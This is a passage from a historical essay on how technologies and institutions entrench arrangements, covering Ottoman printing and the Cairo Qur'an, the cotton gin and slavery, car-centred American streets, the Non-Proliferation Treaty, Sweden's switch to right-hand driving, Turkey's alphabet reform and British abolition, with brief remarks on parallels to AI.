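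The model is attractive mainly because it also explains what the Ottomans did adopt. They took up firearms within decades because guns won territory and made taxes easier to collect, so a general hostility to new technology cannot explain the delay in printing. By 1450, European rulers already depended less on the Church for legitimacy, and universities had broken the monasteries' hold on book production. Coşgel and colleagues add that by the eighteenth century the Ottoman religious hierarchy had lost much of its standing, while provincial notables had become more useful to the sultan. That would explain why Sultan Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to print in Turkish. But nobody has measured legitimacy in any of these cases, and a flexible model can fit a handful of known outcomes fairly easily.

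Historians also dispute whether the sultans ever banned printing. Many histories describe an edict of 1485 by Bayezid II, renewed in 1515 by Selim I on pain of death. Coşgel and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has produced either document, and one historian objected in 1916 that the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. Schwartz's *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) traces the story from early modern European writers to nineteenth-century Ottomans and then to modern historians. In a passage reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), Schwartz argues that the surviving sources do not support the idea of a ban, and that Europeans invented it to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. Schwartz also argues that even asking why the Ottomans were late assumes that printing should have transformed their society as it supposedly transformed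 Europe.

Coşgel and colleagues still think printing had been severely restricted in some way. They point to Ahmed III's decree, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride and will not again be hidden". The phrase suggests that something had stood in the way, but it is weak evidence of a formal ban. Nor does a royal licence to one printer prove that printing had previously been a crime.

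The small output that followed also counts against the idea that a ban was the main obstacle. Müteferrika and his successors published only 33 books in the rest of the eighteenth century. Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution* dates the real beginning of printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking regions to the nineteenth century. Low literacy and a working manuscript trade may have limited printing as much as anything the sultans did, although the presses that operated remained under close control.

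Religious scholars were part of that control. Başaran (2023), in *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, describes the legal opinion that accompanied Müteferrika's permission to print. It excluded Islamic law, theology, Qur'anic commentary and the sayings of the Prophet, and it named three judges to check the printed texts and a fourth scholar to oversee proofreading. Scholars later ran presses and edited books themselves. This evidence comes from after 1727, so it cannot establish what scholars thought two centuries earlier, but it shows that they could use printing for their own purposes when they controlled what was printed.

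### The Cairo Qur'an

The sultan's government lifted its ban on printing works on Islamic subjects in 1802, but printed Qur'ans remained contentious for longer. The most famous of them appeared in Egypt in 1924. Jibril writes that a government-appointed committee produced it because it wanted a single text for religious education, and that people now widely regard it as the official Qur'an.

The committee had to choose among several accepted "readings". Early Arabic writing recorded mainly consonants, and Muslim scholars transmitted slightly different ways of reciting the text. In the tenth century the scholar Ibn Mujahid gave seven of these readings special status, and later scholars accepted others. The Cairo edition uses the reading of Hafs, which is now by far the most common.

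But the spread of Hafs began long before 1924. According to Muhammad Sunni, Ibn al-Jazari, a specialist who died in 1429, reported that people in Egypt, Syria, Yemen and the Hijaz used al-Duri's reading instead. Grodzki (2022), in *Between the lines of the Ḥafṣ and Warš readings of the Qur'an*, dates the primacy of Hafs to the sixteenth century, when the Ottomans adopted it as their norm. The Ottomans therefore gave Hafs its lead before they began printing the Qur'an. Speakers at a conference reported in IDEO's *The Cairo Edition of the Qurʾān 1924* (2021) noted that an Ottoman edition printed in 1874 then circulated widely, including in Egypt.

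The 1924 edition went largely unnoticed when it came out, according to the introduction to a centenary collection in IFAO's *Catalogue des publications*. At the IDEO conference, Ali Akbar reported that Indonesians rarely used it, and Necmettin Gökkır reported that Turkish religious authorities suspected an Egyptian bid to lead the Muslim world. The specialist blog post *Giza1924, KFE* (2024) denies that the edition did much to spread the Hafs reading. An earlier post, *the cairo committee ha ha ha* (2019), disputes that there was real committee work and argues that the only religious scholar among the four named editors adapted an existing copy in another reading, Warsh.

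The wording of the 1924 Cairo school edition spread mainly through a successor, the Medina Qur'an. *Challenging the Cairo Edition* (Bruckmayr 2024) explains how the Syrian calligrapher Uthman Taha combined an Ottoman page layout with the spelling of Cairo's revised 1952 edition. The King Fahd Complex in Medina, which the Saudi government founded in the 1980s, published Taha's version and later employed him to write new ones. The Medina Qur'an differs from the 1952 text in only three minor spellings. By 2019 the complex had produced about 317 million copies, including translations, and it gives more than 1.8 million a year to foreign pilgrims. Much of the 1924 text's present reach is therefore due to Saudi funding and the pilgrimage.

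Printing made the Hafs reading dominant, but others have survived. Grodzki notes that printers still issue Warsh in north-west and west Africa, where the Maliki school of law supports it, and that the closely related reading of Qalun prevails in Libya and parts of Tunisia and Algeria. The Medina complex itself now publishes seven readings besides Hafs. Bruckmayr credits it with a major part in making them more accessible than ever, although its translations all accompany the Hafs text.

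### The same words, different meanings

Most differences between Hafs and Warsh hardly affect the meaning. One possible exception is in the verse about people who find the Ramadan fast too hard and can make amends by feeding the poor, where Hafs has "a needy person" and Warsh has "needy persons". Jurists disagreed about whether someone who breaks the fast should feed one person for each missed day or do a much heavier penance, such as feeding sixty. But Grodzki observes that commentators often ignored the variant and argued directly about the law. Giving everyone the same edition would not have ended their disagreement.

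The Protestant reformers Luther and Zwingli also disagreed about the meaning of a text they both accepted. When they met at Marburg in 1529, they could not agree on what "is" meant in the biblical words "This is my body". Luther believed that Christ's body was truly present in the bread, while Zwingli thought the bread represented it. Their followers remained in separate churches.

Governments and religious authorities have tried to solve this problem by printing an interpretation as well. Bruckmayr points out that the Arabic text of the Medina Qur'an cannot by itself convey the Salafi doctrine that Saudi institutions promote. The Saudi Ministry of Islamic Affairs therefore commissioned a short commentary to fit in the margins, which the complex published and encouraged translators to use. But a close study of some of the complex's translations found that translators had partly adapted them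 to local traditions instead of simply reproducing Salafi views.

Readers have to interpret a commentary too, and it does not cover questions its writers did not foresee. AI might remove that limit if people could ask it what the writers had meant. In the past, the answers had to come from teachers, judges and examiners, so printing entrenched an interpretation only where some authority could keep choosing and rewarding the people who taught it. These authorities were powerful, but they sometimes abandoned their own rules. The Qing court ended the examinations by decree, and a pope replaced the missal that an earlier pope had imposed.

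## The cotton gin, the car and nuclear weapons

The cotton gin, the car and the atomic bomb each helped to entrench an arrangement that many people opposed. The gin made slavery in the American South more profitable, the car reshaped cities, and the bomb gave five governments a head start, which a treaty then turned into legal status as nuclear powers. No single authority could have ended slavery there, given city streets back to pedestrians or changed the list of recognised nuclear powers as easily as the Qing court and the papacy could withdraw the texts they had imposed.

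### Cotton and slavery

Most of the American South could grow only upland cotton, whose short fibres cling to the seeds. In 1793 Eli Whitney, while staying on a Georgia plantation, built a gin (short for "engine") to separate them. Wire teeth on a turning cylinder dragged the fibres through slots too narrow for the seeds.

The table shows cotton output and the number of enslaved people. The cotton figures up to 1830 come from the historian Lewis Cecil Gray, as reproduced in Macmillan's *Technology, Cotton, and Slaves*. The 1860 cotton figure comes from UNCG Libraries' *The Cotton Kingdom and Cotton Production in the Deep South (1820-1860)* (2021), and the population figures come from the US census.

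| Year | Cotton (bales) | Enslaved people |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 3,135 | 698,000 |
| 1800 | 73,145 | 894,000 |
| 1810 | 177,638 | 1,191,000 |
| 1820 | 334,378 | 1,538,000 |
| 1830 | 731,452 | 2,009,000 |
| 1860 | 3,841,000 | 3,954,000 |

DPLA's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery* links the growth in cotton output to the growth in the enslaved population, but the population figures are weaker evidence for the gin's effect than they seem. Cotton output grew more than a thousandfold, while the enslaved population grew less than sixfold, at a fairly steady rate of about 28 percent per decade. The Black population had been growing at about that rate for twenty years before 1790. Congress banned the import of enslaved people from 1808, so most of the later growth came from births, and much of it would probably have happened without cotton.

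Cotton had a clearer effect on where enslaved people lived and what owners would pay for them. About 42 percent of enslaved people in the United States lived in Virginia in 1790, and 12 percent in 1860. Between those years, slaveholders moved or sold roughly a million people from the older states to the new cotton lands further south and west. The average price of an enslaved person rose from $600 to $1,800, according to UNCG Libraries.

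The gin saved labour, yet it increased the demand for enslaved workers because it mechanised only the cleaning of cotton. Cheaper cleaning made it profitable to plant more, and people still had to pick the crop by hand. Machines did not take over picking until the middle of the 20th century. A picking machine in 1793 might well have reduced the demand for enslaved workers.

Profit gave slaveholders a reason to change the law. By 1860 the people they owned had a market value of around $3 billion, more than the country's railways and factories combined. Emancipation without compensation would have wiped out that wealth. Virginia slaveholders who grew no cotton would also have lost theirs, because demand from cotton planters raised the price of everyone who could be sold south. Slaveholders also had unusual political power. The Constitution of 1787 counted three-fifths of the enslaved population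 when allotting House seats, so slave states gained seats for people who could not vote.

They used this power to block the ways slavery might have shrunk. In 1782 Virginia had made it easier for owners to free enslaved people, but from 1806 it required anyone newly freed to leave the state within a year. By 1860 several states had banned owners from freeing people at all. A federal law of 1850 required citizens of free states to help catch people who escaped.

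Opinions about slavery shifted too. Many Virginian slaveholders of Thomas Jefferson's generation had called it an evil that would one day have to end, but in 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called it "a positive good". Southern postmasters held back abolitionist pamphlets, and arguing publicly for emancipation became dangerous. This fits Pierson's account of how political winners entrench themselves.

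A slump in the cotton trade is some evidence that law and opinion could sustain slavery without high profits. Between the mid-1830s and the mid-1840s, the price of cotton fell by about two-thirds and the price of enslaved people also fell, but no cotton state moved towards abolition. Planters may have expected prices to recover, as they did, so the slump does not show that slavery could have survived decades of losses.

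The gin's own importance is open to doubt. Gins already existed when Whitney built his, and he told his father in 1793 that one man and a horse could now do more than fifty men with "the old machines". AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* collected claims about how fast gins worked before and after 1793, many from Angela Lakwete's book *Inventing the Cotton Gin: Machine and Myth in Antebellum America*. It judged such claims "not very reliable", so the size of Whitney's improvement is uncertain.

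If Whitney had not invented his gin, somebody else would probably have found a cheap way to clean upland cotton within a few years, because there was so much money to be made. British spinners had mechanised in the 1760s and 1770s, and Britain's imports of raw cotton grew about sixfold in the 1780s, before Whitney built his machine. A Georgia mechanic, Hodgen Holmes, patented a gin with saw blades in 1796.

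Land and seed also mattered. The United States bought the Louisiana Territory from France in 1803, and in the 1830s the federal government forced Native nations out of much of Georgia, Alabama and Mississippi. Planters bred new cotton varieties from Mexican seed. The economists Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the amount of cotton one person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They mainly credited the new varieties, while the historian Edward Baptist puts more weight on whippings and daily quotas, and neither explanation involves the gin.

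The usual story also exaggerates how weak slavery was before 1793. Northern states were abolishing it, and Virginia's tobacco planters had more enslaved workers than they could profitably use. But at the Constitutional Convention in 1787, delegates from South Carolina and Georgia insisted on keeping the Atlantic slave trade open for another twenty years, which they are unlikely to have done if they expected slavery to fade. Without cotton, slavery would probably still have lasted for decades in the rice country, though over a smaller area and with fewer powerful defenders.

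The cotton boom therefore required some cheap way of removing the seeds, but that method did not make slavery necessary. Slavery lasted 72 years after Whitney's invention, until abolition in 1865. Gins remained in use after abolition, and by 1880 southern farmers, many of them poor tenants, were growing more cotton than the plantations had in 1860.

### How streets became places for cars

In 1906 the median state speed limit in American cities was ten miles an hour. According to the historian Peter Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007), most people regarded the street as a public space where anyone could walk, sell goods or play as long as they did not endanger others. Norton argues that the car's supporters had to change this view before engineers could rebuild cities for driving. A car's main attraction was that it was faster than a horse, but by the standards of 1910 anyone who drove that fast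 was misusing the street.

Motor traffic killed well over 210,000 Americans in the 1920s, and about three-quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. Half of these pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Newspapers, judges and juries mostly blamed the drivers. In 1923, 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motor clubs paid for a large campaign against the proposal, and voters rejected it by seven to one.

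The petition alarmed the industry. Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, had already warned colleagues that bad publicity could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions", and wanted them to persuade people that streets were for vehicles. Laws alone had not worked. Pedestrians ignored painted crosswalks, and when police in Kansas City tried to keep people out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with parasols.

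Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a "jaywalker" was someone too unsophisticated to walk properly in a city. In 1915 the *New York Times* called the word "truly shocking", but safety campaigns, often backed by the motor industry, spread it anyway. In San Francisco in 1920, pedestrians were tried in mock courts before crowds. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they had been jaywalking, and at a safety parade in New York a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown playing a jaywalker. Pedestrians answered with "jay driver", but it never caught on. By 1930, Norton writes, "jaywalker" was a conventional word for people doing what had once been beyond reproach.

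Bunk's *Peter Norton*, a page of excerpts on Norton's work, places the first jaywalking arrests in Kansas City in 1912. It also describes a 1920s Los Angeles traffic ordinance that gave cars priority and became a model for the rest of the country.

A rule or an insult is fairly easy to drop. Virginia in 2021, California in 2023 and New York City in 2025 largely stopped penalising people for jaywalking, yet their streets are still mostly for cars. The norm is hard to abandon because of the way Americans built their towns once they had accepted it.

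Zoning codes, which spread from the 1920s, separated houses from shops and workplaces. After the Second World War most cities required new buildings to provide parking, which pushed buildings further apart. From 1956 the federal government paid 90 percent of the cost of a 41,000-mile network of motorways. Many of them ran through city centres and out to cheap land, where developers built suburbs. Streetcar companies lost passengers and closed.

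Distance then makes the alternatives to driving worse. Suppose people will walk a quarter of a mile to a bus stop, so that each stop serves about 125 acres. At twenty homes to the acre, that is 2,500 households, which could support a frequent bus. At two homes to the acre it is 250, and the bus comes once an hour if at all. Those households buy cars, which leaves the bus with even fewer passengers and gives shops a reason to move next to the motorway. A family that would prefer to live without a car can't move the shops closer, and even a council that wanted to do so would have to wait decades for enough buildings to be replaced. This is another example of Arthur's increasing returns, but here the early choices are built into the physical layout of the place.

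Other cities had the same cars but chose differently. Copenhagen closed its main shopping street to cars in 1962. In 1962 and 1973 Zurich's voters refused to pay for moving public transport underground, which would have left more of the street to drivers, and the city kept its trams. In the late 1960s residents of Vancouver stopped a motorway planned through Chinatown. Motor traffic killed about 3,300 people in the Netherlands in 1971, more than 400 of them children, and parents campaigned under the slogan "Stop the child murder". In 1977 Groningen divided its centre into four sectors and stopped drivers, but not cyclists or pedestrians, from crossing directly between them.

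These examples show that the car did not make one kind of street inevitable. They are weaker evidence that a car-dependent suburb could do the same, because Groningen and Copenhagen had compact centres long before cars. The Dutch also still own roughly one car for every two people.

Historians also disagree about why American cities changed. Scott Bottles concluded from a study of Los Angeles that the public chose cars because it preferred them to crowded streetcars. Clay McShane and others credit motor interests and city planners, who rebuilt cities in ways that left people little choice. The Cincinnati vote could support either account, because the margin was seven to one but one side had far more money.

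I find it harder to accept that the word "jaywalker" was essential.

Great Britain has no general law against jaywalking, yet drivers took over its streets too. Pedestrians have to get out of the way of a fast, heavy car, whether or not anyone calls them jaywalkers. Norton acknowledges that motorists had the power to drive pedestrians from the road and that frightened parents taught their children to look both ways. The campaign probably made the change faster and less contested in the United States. It also shifted the blame for deaths from drivers to pedestrians, which weakened the case for limiting speed.

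### Who counts as a nuclear-weapon state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualified: the United States (1945), the Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960) and China (1964). Because the cut-off had already passed when the treaty opened for signature, no government could rush a test in order to qualify.

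Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the two groups have very different duties. Every member outside the five promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. In return it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology. All parties, including the five, undertake to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", but with no deadline. The treaty therefore doesn't give the five a permanent right to their weapons, but in practice they can keep them for as long as negotiations fail.

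The treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state would be very hard to change. A majority of the parties must approve and then ratify any amendment, and that majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's governing board. India tested a device in 1974, Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and almost everyone believes Israel has them. None of the three has joined, because the treaty would admit them only as states without nuclear weapons.

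Italy and other countries without the bomb did not want to bind themselves forever, so the negotiators settled on a first term of 25 years from the treaty's entry into force in 1970. A conference would then decide by majority vote whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, but it could not choose to let the treaty lapse.

At that conference in 1995, the nuclear powers and their allies had gathered enough support to win a vote on an indefinite extension. Several other governments were unhappy, so the president of the conference, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, put together a package of regular reviews, a commitment to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The conference adopted the extension without a vote on 11 May.

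This decision was much easier to make than it would be to reverse. If the treaty had been extended for only 25 years, countries without nuclear weapons could have demanded progress on disarmament as a condition of the next extension. They gave up that bargaining power when they agreed to an indefinite extension, in return for promises that the nuclear powers have only partly kept. The test ban still has not entered into force, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement at a review conference over a proposal for talks on the Middle Eastern zone.

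A single country can still leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty by giving three months' notice and explaining which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

### The treaty in 2026

The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*, but they have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row. At the most recent one, which ended on 22 May 2026, the main obstacle was a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on including it, according to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference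 president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the deadlock more narrowly on a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022. Chatham House, in *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), argues that the situation has worsened, because Russia alone blocked agreement in 2022, whereas this time the five recognised nuclear powers were divided among themselves. They are also doing less to restrain their own arsenals. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Is the Non-Proliferation Treaty heading toward its twilight years* notes that no agreement limits the size of the American and Russian stockpiles, for the first time since 1972.

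Iran is the more immediate threat to the treaty. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026) reported that Iran has not let inspectors into the sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025, and that the IAEA cannot verify what has happened to Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. In November Iran told the agency it was firmly committed to resuming inspections when conditions allowed. That month, RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) reported that several bills to leave the treaty were ready and awaiting a decision by Iran's leaders.

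When a conference fails to agree on a final document, the treaty remains in force and no country's legal status changes. Its list of five nuclear-weapon states has been the same since 1968. A series of departures could weaken the treaty, as could more countries deciding that membership doesn't protect them. The attacks on Iran could push governments in either direction. They show the risk of being suspected of wanting a bomb, but also that two countries with the bomb can attack one without it.

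The treaty may also deserve less credit than it gets for how few countries have nuclear weapons. Nine have them today, whereas President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes. The technology also made the spread of nuclear weapons easier to limit, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which a country can make only in specialised plants that are hard to hide from inspectors. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to enforce to the extent that people can copy the software, although the large data centres that train the most capable systems are easier to find.

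### The veto came first

The five recognised nuclear powers are also the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, each of which can veto the Council's decisions. They got their seats as the leading Allies of the Second World War, not because they had nuclear weapons. The Allied leaders agreed on the voting rule at Yalta in February 1945, and delegates signed the UN Charter on 26 June, three weeks before the first atomic test and six weeks before Hiroshima. France did not have a bomb until nearly 15 years after it got its veto.

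China's case is less clear-cut. The Nationalist government, which kept China's permanent seat on the UN Security Council after it fled to Taiwan in 1949, never had nuclear weapons. The People's Republic tested one in 1964 but took over the seat only in 1971, after winning a vote in the General Assembly. Nuclear weapons have not brought India or Pakistan permanent seats.

All five permanent members must ratify any amendment to the UN Charter, so the veto would probably have lasted this long without nuclear weapons. Those weapons may have helped Britain and France resist calls to give up their seats as their relative power declined, but it is hard to tell how much, since neither could have lost its seat without agreeing. The veto's effect on nuclear control is easier to see, because a country leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must notify the Security Council, where any of the five can block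 a response.

### Profit, layout and legal status

These arrangements differ most in what happens when people change their minds. A planter who came to think slavery wrong would have had to give up a fortune, so profit sustained slavery partly by discouraging planters from turning against it. The layout of a suburb has less influence on opinion. Residents can agree that they drive too much and still keep driving because the supermarket is four miles away. Most of the world's governments could decide that no state should have nuclear weapons, but they couldn't change the treaty without the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states.

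They also have different weaknesses. Profit depends on prices, so slaveholders were anxious to have the law on their side as well. Roads and houses take decades to replace, but a city can change who may use its streets much sooner, as Groningen did, without other cities' agreement. A legal status can appear unchanged for decades, then quickly lose its force if enough countries stop respecting it.

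Legal status as a nuclear power is the closest parallel to what a government with a lead in AI might seek, since such a status could turn a temporary advantage into a permanent rank. But this rank has not preserved the values of the states that hold it. The Soviet Union was one of the five recognized nuclear powers in 1968. Russia took over its place in 1991 and within a few years, without needing any other country to approve the change of regime, had a new constitution and an economy that the Soviet founders would have abhorred.

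## Entrenched arrangements that were undone

Stephenson's rail gauge and Zhu Xi's commentaries are famous partly because they lasted. Historians studying entrenchment tend to choose such cases and pass over arrangements that collapsed after twenty years. This selection bias makes entrenchment look stronger and more common than it is.

Suppose a hundred customs begin at the same time and each has a 10 percent chance of dying out in any decade. After two centuries, about 12 would be left. A historian who studied only those 12 would see no failures and could probably find a plausible reason why each had survived, even though none had been harder to end than the 88 that disappeared.

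Several countries have changed the side of the road they drive on, a convention Arthur gave as an example of one that is hard to reverse. Baldwin, in *Sweden Changes to Right-Hand Driving*, gives an admittedly incomplete list of countries that changed between 1922 and 1964: Canada, Portugal, Austria, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Argentina and Ethiopia. Drivers in Lisbon and Budapest, for example, once kept to the left. Britain, however, fits Arthur's description well.

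A list of successful reversals has the opposite bias, because it omits the attempts that failed. We can learn from Sweden, Turkey and the British Empire what it took to undo an entrenched arrangement, but not how often such attempts succeed.

### Sweden moves to the right

In 1956, it would have been reasonable to think Sweden was locked into driving on the left. The government's 1963 bill (Kungl. Maj:t, 1963) describes more than thirty years of failed attempts to change this. Expert committees recommended driving on the right in 1935, 1940 and 1954. In 1945, one chamber of parliament agreed to switch, but the other refused. In an advisory referendum in October 1955, 82.9 percent of voters chose to stay on the left and 15.5 percent to switch.

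The 1954 committee thought neither side of the road was better in itself. Its main argument for driving on the right was that Sweden's neighbours did so and more people were crossing the border. Motor vehicles made about 865,000 crossings in 1952 and 3.7 million in 1960. Increasing returns favoured the left while Swedish drivers mostly met one another, but favoured the right more and more as Swedes drove abroad and foreigners drove in Sweden.

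Waiting also made the change more expensive, as the estimates that Baldwin collected show.

| Year of the proposed switch | Estimated cost (million kronor) |
|---|---|
| 1943 | 16 |
| 1946 | 27 |
| 1959 | 215 |
| 1967 | over 600 |

Inflation accounts for only a small part of this increase. By the 1960s, Sweden had far more buses, traffic signals and junctions to convert. Supporters of the switch argued that it was inevitable and that every year of delay raised the cost. The Association for Left-Hand Traffic doubted this, because motorways and flyovers might make a later change simpler, and it demanded a second referendum. Parliament did not hold one, and approved the switch in May 1963 by almost six to one.

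The final cost was about $120 million, or 5 percent of what Sweden spent on motor transport in a year. A special tax on vehicles paid for almost all of it. Most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, as cars do in countries that drive on the right, so owners had to change little except the headlamps. Buses were a bigger problem because their doors were on the wrong side. Operators bought about 4,000 new ones, many of which they would have needed anyway, and had about 3,500 rebuilt. Trains and the Stockholm metro stayed on the left, since they did not share roads with cars.

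A national commission spent four years preparing Sweden to switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Its researchers found that drivers who practised on the right and then went back to the left made more mistakes than those who had not practised, so the commission advised against training people in advance. Workers put up or replaced about 220,000 signs and kept many of the new ones covered until the day of the switch. On Sunday 3 September 1967, traffic in most of the country stopped for five hours and then restarted on the right. Nearly 150,000 volunteers helped pedestrians at busy crossings.

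Swedish road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, then rose to 1,262 in 1968 and 1,307 in 1970, according to the official figures in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2014* (2015). These figures are poor evidence of whether the switch to driving on the right made roads safer. People drove on the left for the first eight months of 1967, and the government lowered speed limits at the changeover. The number of cars was also growing, which could account for the later rise.

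Roesel (2017), in *The causal effect of wrong-hand drive vehicles on road safety*, dealt with this by matching Sweden's accident figures with those of other European countries after 1967, when all of them drove on the right in cars built for it. Roesel then used the same comparison to estimate how many accidents Sweden would have had before 1967 if it had already switched, and concluded that driving on the right reduced the risk of accidents, injuries and deaths by about 30 percent. By this estimate, keeping to the left caused more than 4,000 deaths in Sweden from 1953 to 1966. A driver who sits next to the kerb has a poor view of oncoming traffic when overtaking. According to Popular Science, Roesel also found that lower speed limits probably did not cause the improvement.

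The estimate assumes that the other countries were as good a guide to Sweden before 1967 as after it, which nobody can check directly. If it is even roughly right, Swedish voters chose in 1955 to keep an arrangement that caused nearly 300 deaths a year. Two months after the switch, 57 percent of Swedes approved of it and 20 percent were opposed. Liebowitz and Margolis said nobody had demonstrated a case in which people could profitably have replaced an arrangement but didn't. Left-hand driving in Sweden may therefore be a better example of this than QWERTY.

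### Turkey changes its alphabet

Turkey gave people only months to adapt to a new alphabet. Turks had used Arabic letters for about a thousand years when Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's first president, announced a Latin-based alphabet in August 1928. The bill came before parliament on 1 November. Parliament's record, T.B.M.M.'s *Zabıt Ceridesi* (1928), shows that members agreed unanimously to treat it as urgent and sent it to a committee of fifteen, which had its report ready after a 25-minute recess.

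*Harf Devrimi*, Bilâl Şimşir's entry in the Atatürk Ansiklopedisi, gives the law's deadlines. Newspapers, shop signs and film captions had to use the new letters from 1 December 1928, and new books, government offices and banks had to use them from 1 January 1929. The public could submit applications in the old script until June 1929, and clerks could use it as a kind of shorthand until June 1930. Schools could no longer teach from books printed in the old script.

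Ottoman writers had debated reforming the script since the middle of the 19th century, long before the law. Morse code did not accommodate Arabic letters, so officials had to write some telegraph messages in Latin ones, according to New Lines Magazine's *How Turkey Replaced the Ottoman Language*. In 1922 a committee in Azerbaijan devised a Latin alphabet for the local Turkic language and started a newspaper in it. A congress in Baku recommended that alphabet to the other Soviet Turkic peoples in 1926.

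Few people in Turkey had to unlearn the Arabic script, because only about 1.1 million, roughly 8 percent of the population, could read and write. Everyone else would have had to learn an alphabet from scratch whether or not it changed. The reformers blamed the Arabic script for low literacy, but *Learning to Read (Again)* (2011), a study based on archives and interviews, puts more weight on historical circumstances. It cites one estimate that 34 percent of Ottomans over the age of ten could read in the mid-1890s, and another that 10 to 15 percent of the population could on the eve of the First World War. The estimates are hard to reconcile, but both imply that literacy then fell, which the study attributes mainly to the disruption of the wars. If so, the wars made the new alphabet easier to introduce.

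Şimşir, who greatly admires the reform, credits it with teaching three million people to read and write in five years. The reform was hardest on people who could already read, because their skill was suddenly useless for reading a newspaper or a public notice. Newspapers lost readers for a time, and Istanbul's booksellers were left with stock they couldn't sell. The old script also stayed in use longer than lawmakers intended. Many authors kept submitting manuscripts in it for years, and somebody else had to transcribe them.

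Later generations lost easy access to almost everything written before 1928. The new alphabet was only part of the cause, because in the 1930s the government also began replacing Arabic and Persian words with Turkish ones. In *Modern Turkish*, Lewis attributes the growing obscurity of everything written before the early 1930s to this wider reform. Atatürk's long 1927 speech recounting the founding of the republic was published in Latin letters in 1934, but by the 1960s publishers were issuing it in modernised Turkish. An opinion piece in Worldcrunch argues that a few school classes in the old script would let people read printed texts, but that manuscripts and archival documents would still take years of study.

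Nearly everyone in Turkey can now read, and almost everything they read is in Latin letters, so going back to the Arabic script would be far harder than the change was in 1928. The reform replaced an entrenched standard with one that soon became entrenched itself. Kazakhstan, where almost everyone can read, has been trying since 2017 to move from Cyrillic to Latin letters. A columnist for The New World who visited Almaty and Astana rarely saw a sign in Latin letters.

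### The abolition of slavery in the British Empire

Most people benefit from a convention, such as an alphabet or which side of the road to drive on, as long as everyone follows the same one. Slavery, by contrast, was a power structure whose beneficiaries fought to keep it. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. It paid slaveholders £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending, but nothing to the roughly 800,000 people it freed, most of whom had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

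In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses abolition as a leading example of a moral change that might not have happened. Much of the argument draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown. Slavery existed in ancient Greece and Rome, much of the Islamic world, and parts of East and South Asia. People in many of these societies questioned it, and enslaved people sometimes rebelled. But according to the 80,000 Hours podcast's summary of Brown's view, nobody mounted a lasting moral campaign against it until the British movement of the 18th century. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect such campaigns to have started more than once.

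The timing of the British campaign also seems to have depended on events that could have gone differently. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces it to the American Revolution and its aftermath. During the war, each side accused the other of hypocrisy for talking about liberty while profiting from slavery. After Britain's defeat, opposing the slave trade was a way to restore the country's moral reputation. Quakers and evangelical Anglicans, who had their own religious reasons to object, formed a committee in London in 1787. If Britain had kept its American colonies, the abolitionists would have faced opposition from slaveholders in Virginia and South Carolina as well as Jamaica.

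The best-known alternative explanation is economic. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that the West Indian sugar colonies were in decline after the American Revolution, and that Britain's new industrialists wanted free trade and had little use for a protected sugar business. In his view, humanitarians were attacking an institution that had already lost its economic importance.

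Seymour Drescher replied to Williams in *Econocide* (1977) that the West Indies' decline followed abolition and was partly a result of it. The West Indies accounted for about as large a share of British overseas trade just before 1807 as they had in the 1770s. Britain had also recently captured Trinidad and part of Guiana, where planters could have put many more enslaved people to work on fertile land. MacAskill sides with Drescher in a passage reproduced in *The Abolishment of Slavery and the British Empire* (2023) and cites Brown's remark that few historians still hold the economic view.

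A weaker version of Williams's argument survives. Historians such as David Ryden point to a sugar glut in the years before 1807, which could have made planters less able to resist a ban on importing more enslaved workers. But a glut does not mean that slavery was dying, and the American cotton slump of the 1840s did not move any cotton state towards abolition. Drescher's case is also stronger for 1807 than for 1833, because by 1833 the sugar colonies mattered less to Britain and their owners had more reason to accept a payout.

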